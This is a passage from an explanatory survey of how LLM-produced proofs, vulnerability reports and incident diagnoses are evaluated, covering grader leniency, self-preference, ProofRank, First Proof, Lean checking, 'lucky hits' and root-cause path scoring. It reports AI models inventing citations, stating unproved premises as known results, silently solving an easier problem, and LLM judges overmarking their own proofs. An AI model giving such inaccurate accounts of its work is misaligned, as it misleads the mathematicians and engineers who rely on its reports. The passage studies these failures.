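| Grader B | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6.5 | 12.5 | 0.48 |

Grader B ranks the proofs correctly, and its scores have a Pearson correlation of 0.997 with the expert's. Its QWK is much lower because it scores the weak proofs too high.

*REFGRADER* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) points out that QWK, like ordinary kappa, can be low despite high agreement when nearly all the marks are the same. This matters for hard contests, where weak models mostly get zeros, so it helps to report the average error in points as well.

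### How well language models mark

Early automatic graders resembled Grader B. Petrov and colleagues gave three models the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of a marked proof. One of them, o3-mini, gave its own USAMO 2025 proofs 19.5 points out of 42, while the experts gave them 0.9. Another, o4-mini, graded more like the experts overall, but it gave 41.3% more points to proofs by OpenAI's models, and this bias would distort any ranking.

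Mahdavi and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro mark MathArena's collection of 2025 Olympiad proofs in one pass, without a reference solution. Its marks had a correlation of 0.67 with human marks, but a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of only 0.36. They were within a point of the human mark 32% of the time. Always giving the most common mark would have come that close 56% of the time, even though the researchers had removed most of the proofs marked zero. Gemini gave too many points mainly to proofs that deserved 4 or less. It was much better at separating correct proofs from incorrect ones than at deciding how much an incomplete proof was worth.

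Ma and colleagues tested how much a reference solution and a marking scheme help a grader. The table gives the average error, in points, for four of their six graders.

| Grader | Neither | Reference only | Scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |

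The marking scheme helped all six grader models more than the reference solution did. Adding the reference solution to the scheme helped only o3. The scheme specifies how many marks an incomplete proof should get, whereas the reference solution shows only a complete proof. But the experts had marked with the same schemes, so some of the models' agreement with them may come from the shared schemes rather than from reading the mathematics correctly.

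Combining several runs of the best set-up, which Ma and colleagues call ProofGrader, reduced the error to 0.93 points. They used it to pick the best of 16 proofs for each problem. The proofs it picked averaged 4.14 points, compared with 2.48 for those picked by a grader that only marks proofs right or wrong and 4.62 for those the experts picked. Partial credit is useful because all 16 proofs of a hard problem may be wrong, and a right-or-wrong grader can't identify the closest one.

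#### Leniency at university level

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) moved the test to university mathematics. Five models wrote proofs for 272 problems, and 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours marking them on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.9 as the pass mark. Seven LLM judges then marked the same proofs.

The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. DeepSeek-V3 came closest to that rate with 72.2%, and Llama 4 Maverick had the highest, 90.2%. DeepSeek-V3's rate was close to the experts' because its two kinds of error largely cancelled out. It passed 39.6% of the proofs that the experts had failed, and failed 12.3% of those they had passed. Even GPT-5.2 Pro, which had the lowest leniency rate, passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8% of them.

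The judges' bias also varied by subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's marks were 0.36 too high on average and Qwen 2.5 Max's were 0.30 too high. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3's and Grok 4's marks were about 0.15 too low, probably because they penalized proofs for omitting routine steps that the experts did not require. A single correction for leniency would therefore make the marks less accurate in some subjects. Appearance also seems to have affected some marks. Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick tended to give slightly higher marks to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, while GPT-5.2 Pro didn't.

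Gonzalez and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter marking guide that penalized advanced theorems used without derivation. The experts had used the ordinary guide, so applying the stricter one should have lowered the model's agreement with them. The correlation fell only from 0.69 to 0.67, which suggests that the extra rules had little effect on the model's marking. This is compatible with the ProofBench result, which compares marking with a problem-specific scheme to marking without one.

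#### Planted errors

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (October 2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues built a test from correct solutions to USAMO 2025. They chose a target mark for each copy and inserted errors that would lower its mark to the target under the marking scheme. Two experts independently marked the 48 resulting proofs, with a QWK of 0.76 between them.

The researchers compared 14 of the study's 20 models on these proofs. None reached a QWK of 0.70, a common minimum for automatic marking in education, even with the marking scheme and a reference solution. Without either, the best QWK was 0.53. Some small models, including GPT-5-mini, did worse with the extra material because they couldn't follow the reference solution and invented details.

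Ospanov and colleagues improved models' marking with MABGrader, a method that has the model write a case for each mark from 0 to 7, then judge how fair each case is. An algorithm chooses which cases to review again, so that most of the effort goes to marks that are still plausible. Compared with a majority vote over 16 ordinary attempts using MathArena's prompt, MABGrader raised QWK from 0.45 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.30 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B. It raised QWK only from 0.64 to 0.66 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was already the best of the four models tested.

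#### MathArena's panel and self-preference

MathArena's results for USAMO 2026 look much better. Three models marked the proofs as a panel, and experts then reviewed every mark. The first row of the table gives the percentage of marks that three of the contestants received after this review. The other rows show how many percentage points the automatic marks were above or below those final scores.

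| Marked by | GPT-5.4's proofs | Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs | Claude Opus 4.6's proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts (final mark) | 95.2% | 74.4% | 47.0% |
| Panel | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | +0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | +0.6 | +6.0 | +11.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 0 | +11.3 | +19.1 |

For these three contestants, GPT-5.4's marks alone were slightly closer to the final marks than the panel's were. The other two judges overmarked their own proofs by 11 to 12 points, and Gemini overmarked Claude's by 19. This pattern fits leniency towards weak proofs better than self-preference, since a proof that deserves few marks leaves more room for overmarking. When Gonzalez and colleagues allowed for the quality of each proof and the general strictness of each judge, they found almost no preference for models from the same family (between −0.014 and +0.033 on their scale from 0 to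 1). The large bias that o4-mini showed in 2025 is therefore not typical of all judges.

Two things likely explain why MathArena's judges did so well and Ospanov and colleagues' did not. First, MathArena's experts were reviewing existing marks, which makes agreement easier than marking from scratch. Second, Ospanov and colleagues' planted errors sit in copies of the reference solutions, where everything around them looks right, so a grader that handles ordinary proofs well may still miss a subtle one.

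### Quality among correct proofs

Two correct proofs can both deserve 7 points and still differ greatly in how easy they are to read and check. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, introduced ProofRank, which compares models on five properties of their correct proofs:

- **Conciseness:** a strong model shortens the proof as far as it can without changing the argument. The score is the original number of words divided by the new number, so a proof that shrinks from 350 words to 100 scores 3.5, and lower is more concise.
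- **Computational ease:** an LLM judge decides which of two proofs relies less on heavy calculation and case-by-case checking.
- **Cognitive simplicity:** the judge decides which of two proofs is easier to follow.
- **Diversity:** the model solves the same problem four times, and another model groups the correct solutions by technique. Four solutions that use the same technique get the lowest score.
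- **Adaptivity:** the model has to solve the problem with a technique named in the prompt.

The comparisons between models are turned into chess-style ratings. Adaptivity is the only quality for which one direction is always better. An expert may want a short proof, while a student needs the steps that an expert would skip.

The 382 problems all have final answers, so a relatively cheap judge can check the answer first and then look for gaps in the argument. GPT-5.6 Sol had the most correct solutions (93.4%) and was the most adaptive. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 72.0% and wrote the most concise proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs were on average 3.5 times as long as they needed to be. Adaptivity correlated strongly with accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.89), partly because only correct attempts count towards it. The other four properties correlated more weakly with accuracy (0.2 to 0.4), so accuracy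 is a poor guide to how pleasant a model's proofs are to read.

ProofRank compares two models only on problems that both solved. Without this rule, the five most accurate models lost rating points in 18 of 20 cases, and weaker models mostly gained. Wrong proofs can look elegant because they leave out the hard part. Similarly, when the researchers asked for very short proofs, conciseness ratings rose sharply, but the typical model's accuracy fell by 10.9 percentage points because it skipped steps that the argument needed.

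### Proofs of research problems

Contest problems come with known solutions and a settled idea of what a full proof contains, but research problems often have neither. First Proof, a project by a group of mathematicians, tests AI systems on questions from current research whose solutions are not yet public. In February 2026, companies and the public had a week to try the first batch of ten problems. Together they solved at least six, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department, but the organizers found some of the solutions nearly impossible to check.

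The organizers made the second batch, in June, more formal. Nature described it as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. Referees graded the solutions without knowing who or what had written them. Harvard CMSA's *First Proof, Second Batch* (2026) lists the four possible grades: essentially flawless, publishable with minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. A proof counted as correct if its flaws were minor and easy to patch. Some proofs were borderline, so Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gives the best system's result as "six or seven" out of ten.

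For the third batch, in October, about 30 experts gave separate scores for correctness, exposition (how clearly the proof is written) and attribution (whether it credits earlier work), according to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026). Wrong answers now lost points, to encourage systems to submit nothing when they had no good solution. Anthropic's system, Siege, left some problems unanswered.

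First Proof (2026) reported that the best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine of the ten problems, while GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own. ProofCouncil is an academic team's software that runs several companies' models together. Every submission from the one system built on an open-weight model, Kimi K3, contained major errors. The leading systems did less well on citations and exposition. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's, and a third of ProofCouncil's solutions got a negative average score for exposition. A mathematician who wants to build on a result needs to know where its parts came from, and a count of correct proofs doesn't show whether the solutions provide that information.

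#### How research proofs go wrong

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, sorted the errors that mathematicians described after the first batch into four kinds:

- **Fabricated citations:** the model relies on a paper or lemma that doesn't exist.
- **Smuggled premises:** the model states something false or unproved as if it were common knowledge. In one case, it called a false claim "a fundamental result" of the field, then reasoned correctly from it to the wrong answer.
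- **A changed problem:** the model solves an easier question without saying so. One problem asked for a random process with a given long-run behaviour and ruled out constructions that simply build that behaviour in. The model used a standard method that does exactly this.
- **Parts that don't fit together:** the model proves something near each point of a surface but never shows that the local pieces agree where they overlap.

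These errors call for different checks. A search can expose an invented paper, and a careful reader can check whether the proof solves the problem that was set. A smuggled premise is harder to find because there is no citation to look up. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee searched eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument", and had another model judge whether each flagged claim needed support. By their own reading, all eight proofs contained a smuggled premise, but the search caught it in only four. In most of the others, the model had applied a real result in a setting where it doesn't hold. The missed cases show why a keyword search is not enough, though eight proofs from one older model can't show how common each kind of error is.

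### Formal checking

A proof in Lean avoids most of these problems. The author, human or machine, writes the theorem and the proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that each inference follows from the rules of logic and from results already proved. Lean rejects an unjustified premise or an invented lemma because everything except a few declared axioms must be proved. It checks the whole argument, while the solver-based checks of ordinary prose described earlier cover only a translation of separate steps.

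A formal checker can also locate errors. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, had 24 models write proofs in a very simple notation for logic. Their checker ignores formatting slips and reports the first real error, which helps distinguish models that can't plan a proof from those that plan well but make mistakes in the details. Models often made inferences in their own proofs that they correctly rejected when shown them in isolation. This is one reason to have a model check individual steps after it finishes the proof.

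Lean doesn't check whether a formal theorem matches what the mathematician meant. For example, if a translation of "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" leaves out the condition that the two numbers are prime, Lean will accept a proof that writes each even number as 1 plus the number before it. The proof is valid, but it proves a trivial theorem instead of the intended one. Formal checking can therefore miss a changed problem, the third kind of error in the list above.

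MathArena's Lean test uses statements from recent research papers. A language model translates each statement into Lean, and an expert checks the translation by hand. A separate program checks that a submitted proof hasn't used features of Lean to change the statement's meaning. In spring 2026, the best models proved 17% of the 41 statements.

By October, formal proofs of research results were appearing in bulk. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the model had tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, and that 42% came with a complete Lean proof. In November, the Xena Project, a blog about Lean, reported that about 45% of the papers had checkable code. When Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October,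 nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Human readers of the papers with Lean code mainly have to make that comparison, which is much quicker than checking the proofs, but someone still has to read the argument in the other papers.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch, and repaired 14 others. The published counts don't show whether any of the three had Lean code. If none did, the withdrawals aren't evidence against formal checking. If one did, the error must have been in the formal statement or in a written argument that differed from the formal one, because Lean would have rejected a proof that depended on the wrong sign.

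## Security and incident diagnosis: correct verdicts with wrong explanations

A C program copies a network address with the standard function strncpy. In one branch, the call can read past the end of the data it should copy, which is a security flaw. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond True or False*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether the code was vulnerable, and it correctly answered yes. But its explanation attributed the flaw to a later line, where the function sprintf writes text without checking the length, and described the faulty strncpy call as good practice.

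Accuracy, precision and recall all count this answer as a success. It is a lucky hit, a correct vulnerability verdict with a wrong explanation.

### Explanations of 114 known flaws

Lu and colleagues tested ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, on 114 documented vulnerabilities in real software. They gave each model the vulnerable code and the patched version, along with related code from the same project. In one prompt they asked only whether the code was vulnerable, and in another they also named the type of flaw to look for.

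For each flaw, GPT-5 compiled a short reference account of the cause from the official description, the patch and the developers' discussions. For 100 of the flaws, two researchers worked out the cause without seeing GPT-5's version, and their conclusions matched it every time. Experts determined the cause of the other 14, where the evidence had been unclear. GPT-5 then judged whether each model's explanation gave the same cause as the reference.

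The models gave 2,394 correct verdicts, and 725 of these (30.3%) came with a wrong explanation. The share was 34.6% with the basic prompt and 26.1% when the prompt named the type of flaw.

The verdicts were not much better than guesses. Of the 4,560 verdicts, 2,394 (52.5%) were correct, and random guessing would average 50% because half of the samples were vulnerable. The correct verdicts include some "safe" verdicts on patched code, because the basic prompt produced 1,172 correct verdicts and ten models can detect 114 flaws at most 1,140 times. The 30.3% is therefore not the share of detections that were correct by luck.

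Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had F1 scores of about 60% to 65% for detection alone, but only 29% to 50% when the explanation also had to be right. With the basic prompt, Llama-3.1-8B found over 80% of the flaws but correctly explained fewer than 10%.

To check GPT-5's judgments, two researchers read 400 of the explanations, half of which it had accepted. After practising on 40, they labelled the other 360 independently, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.85. GPT-5 was wrong about 9% of the explanations it had rejected and 1.5% of those it had accepted, so it was slightly too strict. If the same error rates hold for the correct verdicts, about 28.6% of those verdicts actually have wrong explanations.

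#### Pairs and rewritten code

A model that understands a flaw should explain it in the vulnerable version and recognize that the patch removes it. Each of the ten models did both for fewer than 30% of the vulnerable and patched pairs. That 30% is a share of all pairs, including those where the model never found the flaw, so it doesn't support Lu and colleagues' conclusion that a model that correctly identifies a flaw fails to understand the patch more than 70% of the time. If a model explains 40 of 100 flaws and also gets the patch right for 25 of those 40, its pair score is 25%, but it failed on only 15 of the 40 patches, or 38%.

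Lu and colleagues also tested whether models still explain flaws correctly after harmless changes to the code. They took 100 small programs from the Juliet Test Suite, a collection of artificial programs with known flaws, and made changes that left the flaws in place, such as renaming variables and inserting code that never runs. With the basic prompt, the average F1 for correctly explained flaws fell from 53.5% to 26.8%. When the prompt named the type of flaw, it fell from 62.0% to 47.5%.

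Some models were much more sensitive than others. With the basic prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 69% to 23%, while QwQ-32B fell from 89% to 72%. At least in programs this simple, a correct explanation can therefore depend on familiar names and layout as well as on what the code does.

An earlier test, SecLLMHolmes, a 2024 set of 228 code scenarios, had shown the same weakness in verdicts. Safdar, Mateen and colleagues (2026), who took the test cases for their *QuiLL* framework from it, report that renaming functions or variables, or adding a library function, led PaLM 2 to a wrong assessment in 26% of cases and GPT-4 in 17%.

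#### Twelve kinds of wrong explanation

From the explanations they read by hand, Lu and colleagues identified 12 types of failure in four groups:

- **Focus (one type):** the model analyses the wrong part of the code.
- **Code comprehension (four types):** it misreads how data moves, which lines run under which conditions, what happens inside a function, or how functions affect each other.
- **Logic (four types):** it ignores evidence against its conclusion, mistakes a superficial feature for the cause, starts from a false assumption, or contradicts itself.
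- **Generation (three types):** it invents code that isn't there, builds a far-fetched attack from weak clues, or pads the explanation with generic statements.

GPT-5 then sorted all 2,846 wrong explanations by type of error, with a kappa of 0.72 against the human labels. Comprehension and logic errors were the most common for every model. A typical logic error was to report a danger while ignoring a check elsewhere in the code that prevents it. Errors also tended to occur together, because a model that misreads a condition will later reason from that misreading.

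The researchers' remedy, DAGVUL, trains a model to write its analysis as a dependency graph. The graph starts from facts in the code, every later step must cite the steps it relies on, and each branch must end in a confirmed flaw or a reason why the code is safe. The training reward depends on whether the graph is complete and whether its conclusion matches the reference, but it doesn't check each step in between.

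On 114 code samples from another dataset, DAGVUL raised the F1 for correctly explained flaws from 65.7% to 71.0% for Qwen3-8B with the basic prompt. The trained model raised far fewer false alarms, which increased precision from 57% to 92%, but it also correctly explained fewer flaws, so recall fell from 77% to 58%.

### Counting a wrong explanation

To compute precision and recall with explanations taken into account, a researcher has to decide where a lucky hit belongs in the four counts. Lu and colleagues use these rules:

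| Code | Verdict | Explanation | Ordinary count | Adjusted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Right cause | True positive | True positive |
| Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Wrong cause | True positive | False negative |
| Vulnerable | Safe | Ignored | False negative | False negative |
| Patched | Safe | Ignored | True negative | True negative |
| Patched | Vulnerable | Wrong | False positive | False positive |
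| Patched | Vulnerable | Sound | False positive | True negative |

If a model flags vulnerable code but gives the wrong explanation, the result counts as a miss because the model didn't find the flaw. The last row is for rare cases where a model flags patched code but correctly describes how the patch works or raises a different concern. The rules are stricter for vulnerable code than for patched code. They also ignore the explanation for a "safe" verdict, so a model can get a true negative even if its reasoning is bad.

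#### Lucky hits in whole repositories

The term "lucky hit" comes from *DREA* (Sun and Meng, 2026), which tested models on 100 vulnerabilities in Python projects and their patches. DREA is a two-agent system in which a strong model forms hypotheses about possible flaws and a cheaper model searches the project's files for evidence.

Some flaws can't be found without this search. In one project, a function for publishing a draft looks safe on its own because it checks whether the user has permission to publish. But the check isn't tied to the particular draft, and the project's default policy lets any user pass it. Other functions in the same project do check permission for the individual draft, which suggests that this one is wrong.

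For each detected flaw, a judge (GPT-4.1) received the official description, the patch and the model's final analysis. It assessed four criteria:

1. Does the type of flaw match the documented type?
2. Does the analysis identify the relevant code?
3. Does it give the correct root cause?
4. Does it describe an attack that fits the actual flaw?

The lucky hit rate is then:

**Lucky hit rate** = detected flaws with an inaccurate explanation ÷ all detected flaws

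Two security researchers checked 50 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 96% and 94% of them. They agreed with each other on 92%.

| Model directing DREA | Flaws detected (of 100) | Well explained | Lucky hit rate | False alarms (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80 | 36 | 55.0% | 45 |
| GLM-4.7 | 59 | 32 | 45.8% | 38 |
| GPT-5.2 | 53 | 36 | 32.1% | 28 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 each explained 36 flaws correctly. DeepSeek-V3.2 had much higher recall only because it flagged more flaws without explaining them correctly, and it also raised more false alarms.

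When the same models were given only the function in question, without access to the rest of the project, their lucky hit rates were between 26% and 46%. For DeepSeek-V3.2, searching the project raised the number of well-explained flaws from 23 to 36, but also the number of lucky hits from 16 to 44. Sun and Meng suggest that the additional flaws were harder to explain.

#### Three rules, three precisions

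There is another way to count lucky hits. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM4Vuln*, treat a report that names the wrong type of flaw as both a false alarm and a miss, because it describes a flaw that isn't there and overlooks the one that is. Writing W for these reports:

**Precision** = TP / (TP + FP + W)

**Recall** = TP / (TP + FN + W)

Here TP covers only reports with the right type, and FN only flaws that the model called safe. In DREA's test, DeepSeek-V3.2 had 36 well-explained detections, 44 lucky hits, 45 false alarms and 20 misses. Sun and Meng don't calculate adjusted precision and recall, but both follow from their counts:

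| Treatment of lucky hits | DeepSeek-V3.2: precision | DeepSeek-V3.2: recall | GPT-5.2: precision | GPT-5.2: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As successes | 80/125 = 64% | 80/100 = 80% | 53/81 = 65% | 53/100 = 53% |
| As misses | 36/81 = 44% | 36/100 = 36% | 36/64 = 56% | 36/100 = 36% |
| As misses and false alarms | 36/125 = 29% | 36/100 = 36% | 36/81 = 44% | 36/100 = 36% |

The second rule excludes lucky hits from the precision calculation, even though someone still has to read those reports. The third rule is more useful to a team deciding whether a tool is worth its time, because its precision is the share of all reports that correctly explain a flaw. For DeepSeek-V3.2, that share is below 30%.

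*LLM4Vuln* uses an easier test than DREA, since an explanation only has to name the right type of flaw. Its judge, GPT-4.1, compared types correctly in 97% to 98% of sampled cases for Java and C/C++, and in 81% for Solidity, a language for programs that run on blockchains.

#### Scores that hide the difference

Some researchers combine the verdict and the explanation into a single number. Safdar and colleagues give 0.6 points for a correct verdict and add 0.4 times the cosine similarity between the model's explanation and the reference. In their example, a video program uses numbers from a file as positions in a list without checking that they are in range. Three of the models responded as follows:

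| Model | Verdict | Explanation | Similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Right | Identifies the unchecked numbers | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3-8B | Right | Blames unrelated parts of the code | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4 | Wrong | Claims that the code checks its input | 0.37 | 0.15 |

Llama's correct verdict with a wrong explanation scores only 0.15 points below Gemini's correct verdict with a correct explanation. The similarity measure is also unreliable, since it gives GPT-4's explanation, which contradicts the reference, a slightly higher score than Llama's. Reporting verdicts and explanations separately is more informative. When the models could see similar past flaws, Gemini gave a correct verdict with a correct reason in 19.2% of its runs and with an incorrect reason in 31.3%, so about 62% of its correct verdicts had the wrong reason.

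Pair-correctness is the share of pairs in which a model labels both versions correctly, and it penalizes models that flag everything. Such a model has a recall of 100% and an F1 of 67% on a set of pairs, but its pair-correctness is zero. DREA scored 42% with DeepSeek-V3.2, 34% with GLM-4.7 and 30% with GPT-5.2. Without access to the project, the three models scored between 19% and 26%, about the same as the 25% average from tossing a coin for each version. But pair-correctness depends only on verdicts, so a correct verdict with a wrong explanation still counts.

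### Whether the explanations are really wrong

In these studies, an explanation counts as wrong if it doesn't match the documented flaw, but the model may have found a real flaw that nobody had documented. Sun and Meng count such a finding as a wrong explanation, or as a false alarm if the code is patched.

Models do find undocumented flaws. *LLM4Vuln* reports that bug bounty programmes, which pay for reports of new vulnerabilities, confirmed 14 of the 29 findings submitted to them. Some lucky hits may therefore be real discoveries. But Sun and Meng found that wrong explanations often gave "insufficient input validation" as the flaw, whatever the actual flaw was, which looks more like a stock answer than a discovery. They didn't check how many of the lucky hits described a real flaw. Experts could find out by trying to build a working attack from each explanation. Even a real discovery would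 leave the documented flaw unexplained, so it would not help a programmer who needs to fix that one.

The studies may also be too lenient, because an explanation can name the right cause and still contain false steps. Lu and colleagues' judge compares only the cause, so it accepts such an explanation. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) checks the steps instead. In its example, a function frees an entry's memory and then writes the entry's name to a log. This is a use-after-free flaw, in which a program uses memory it has already freed.

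A model correctly reported a use-after-free but attributed it to an earlier line, because an out-of-date comment suggested that a helper function had already freed the entry. The same comment misled an LLM judge into accepting the explanation. A test that compares only the type of flaw would also have accepted the report.

Hu and colleagues' system, VERA, has the model fill in a structured record instead of writing free prose. The record lists each operation on a piece of memory and whether that memory is allocated or freed at each point. A program checks claims, such as whether a named variable exists, against the code and uses a language model only for questions of meaning. VERA also checks for contradictions between the steps and the verdict.

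The method doesn't need a reference, so it doesn't penalize a model for reporting an undocumented flaw, but it can't show whether the model missed the documented one. Hu and colleagues report that reasoning errors were as common when the verdict was correct as when it was incorrect.

### Results on newer models

Most of the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, but Hu and colleagues also tested four newer ones in 2026. Each model assessed 64 functions with use-after-free flaws and their patched versions, and two security experts read every response. The last column gives the share of responses with claims that the experts couldn't verify from the code provided, such as assumptions about what another function does.

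| Model | Accuracy | Flagged both versions | Named the right type | Unverifiable claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60% | 44% | 16% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 33% | 13% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59% | 42% | 13% | 34% |
| Gemma 4 (26B) | 46% | 58% | 3% | 22% |

GPT-5.5's accuracy and 49% false-alarm rate imply that it flagged about 69% of the vulnerable functions, but it named the right type for only 16%. The gap between verdicts and explanations is still large on this test.

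The figures for flaw types may be too harsh, because the types overlap. Claude Sonnet 5 often supported its verdicts with outside knowledge, such as references to published vulnerabilities, and 61% of the claims it cited were wrong. As an example of a wrong citation, Hu and colleagues give a vulnerability caused by a reference-counting error, which they say is not a use-after-free. But a program that miscounts how many of its parts still need a piece of memory may free that memory too early, so the same defect can fit both descriptions.

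The models also saw only a slice of each project, and whether a function looks safe can depend on code elsewhere. Lu and colleagues tested two coding agents that could search the whole project. Claude Code had an F1 of 78.5% for correctly explained flaws and Codex had 81.4%, compared with about 70% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without this access. Results on isolated functions may therefore understate what current agents can do, but the agent test was small and exploratory, and it didn't assess how the agents chose their evidence.

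### Tracing a failure through a cloud system

Large online services consist of many small programs that depend on each other, so a fault in one can cause errors in another. To find the original fault, engineers check log messages, records of requests between the programs, and measurements such as memory use. As with security flaws, an agent can correctly name the source of the errors for the wrong reasons.

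In OpenRCA, a widely used test of this skill, an agent must find the cause of a failure in a 30-minute window of data. Depending on the question, it must identify the faulty component, the reason for the fault, the time the fault began (to within 60 seconds), or a combination of these. It gets the full score only if every requested answer is right. In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, Gopal and Krishnan (2026) extracted about 2 gigabytes of data for each window. The strongest earlier results they cite range from 34% to 47% across the three parts of the test.

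OpenRCA grades only these final answers. *OpenRCA 2.0* adds labels for each step in the fault's spread. In the summary given by *DataTrace* (2026), the main finding is that a large share of correct diagnoses are ungrounded.

#### Scoring the path of a fault

Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, score the path with two versions of F1. Node F1 measures whether the agent identified the affected services, and edge F1 measures whether it identified the links along which the fault spread:

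**Node F1** = 2 × services in both paths ÷ (services reported + services in the true path)

**Edge F1** = 2 × links in both paths ÷ (links reported + links in the true path)

Suppose a shop's database slows down, which delays the payment service, then the checkout and finally the website. Three agents all correctly blame the database, but they report different paths:

| Reported path | Node F1 | Edge F1 |
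|---|---|---|
| Database → payments → checkout → website | 1 | 1 |
| Database → payments; database → checkout → website | 1 | 0.67 |
| Database → website | 0.67 | 0 |

Reversing a link also makes it wrong. An engineer who relied on the third report would know where the fault began but could not check the explanation against the services in between.

The researchers collected 5,000 trajectories from nine kinds of agent on 500 failures in a test system. They worked out each failure's true path from records of the fault the test's designers had introduced and from the system's data. Agents had more trouble reconstructing the links than identifying the affected services, even when they named the right source. They reported their paths in a final summary and didn't have to verify each link, so edge F1 measures the quality of the explanation rather than what the agent investigated.

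Lu, Fang and colleagues compared the agents' queries during the investigation with the true path. Successful runs mostly stayed on affected services and used what they found to choose the next query. Failed runs drifted to unrelated services or repeated shallow queries. In one run, the agent came closer than its final answer alone would show. It reached the faulty service but didn't inspect its measurements, then returned to the service where the symptoms had appeared and blamed that instead.

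The researchers built two safeguards against such failures, one to keep the agent's claims tied to evidence and one to verify its diagnosis. Together, the safeguards raised the share of correctly named sources by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points across the agents and datasets tested.

#### Valid paths and reasoning failures

A weaker test checks only whether a reported path is possible. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) gave six open models a map of each system's components and counted a path as valid if all its links were on the map, even if the fault hadn't travelled along them.

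On one system, when Llama 3.3 and Qwen3-32B planned their investigation in advance, their first guesses located the fault about equally often (31% and 29%). But 72% of Llama's first paths were valid, compared with 11% of Qwen's. Qwen still got both the location and the type of fault right slightly more often (24% against 23%). A valid path is therefore poor evidence of a correct diagnosis, although an impossible path shows that the explanation is wrong.

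Riddell and colleagues also listed 16 kinds of reasoning failure and had GPT-5 look for them in 3,073 traces. Some concern evidence, such as inventing an alert or blaming the component that reported a symptom. Others concern the investigation, such as going round in circles. Four of them were the clearest predictors of a wrong diagnosis:

- settling on one hypothesis too early
- repeating steps without making progress
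- choosing evidence arbitrarily
- keeping a belief after contrary evidence appears

When one of these failures was present, the share of correct diagnoses was at least 15 percentage points lower. This doesn't prove that the failures caused the wrong diagnoses, because a difficult case could lead to both.

Two other failures, including reliance on insufficient evidence, seemed to make a correct diagnosis more likely. The scoring method explains this. Each model had to give three hypotheses, and a run counted as correct if any of them was right and as having a failure if any of them contained one. A model could therefore give a sound first hypothesis, stretch the evidence to produce two more, and appear to have succeeded because of the weak evidence. Scoring each hypothesis separately would avoid the problem.

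#### Missing evidence or faulty reasoning

A wrong diagnosis may also mean that the data didn't contain enough evidence. To distinguish this from faulty reasoning, Gopal and Krishnan give a second agent the correct answer and have it look for a chain of evidence that leads to it. If the agent finds one, they classify the mistake as a reasoning gap, and otherwise as ambiguous data. The method probably overcounts reasoning gaps, because an agent that knows the answer may construct a chain that nobody could have identified without knowing the answer.

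Gopal and Krishnan turned the audits into rules for telling faults apart and tested the rules on a separate deployment of the same system. With these rules, GPT-5.2's share of fully correct answers rose from 14.1% (11 of 78 cases) to 35.9% (28 of 78). With rules that people had written with an AI assistant, the share was 24.4%.

A fixed five-step reasoning procedure was less helpful. Without the new rules, removing the procedure raised the number of solved cases from 11 to 22, although the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Deleting only its instruction to favour the earliest fault produced a net gain of 8 solved cases.

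## Coding tasks: the patch, the route to it and the reasoning behind it

Coding tasks have a stronger outcome check than security verdicts or incident diagnoses, because a computer can run the repaired program. But a program can pass its tests even if the repair is incomplete, the agent found it by trial and error, or the reasoning behind it is wrong.

### How SWE-bench decides that an issue is resolved

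The best-known test of coding agents, SWE-bench, uses real bug reports and feature requests ("issues") from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. Epoch AI describes the two sets of tests that decide the result:

- **Fail-to-Pass** tests fail on the original code and should pass once the issue is fixed.
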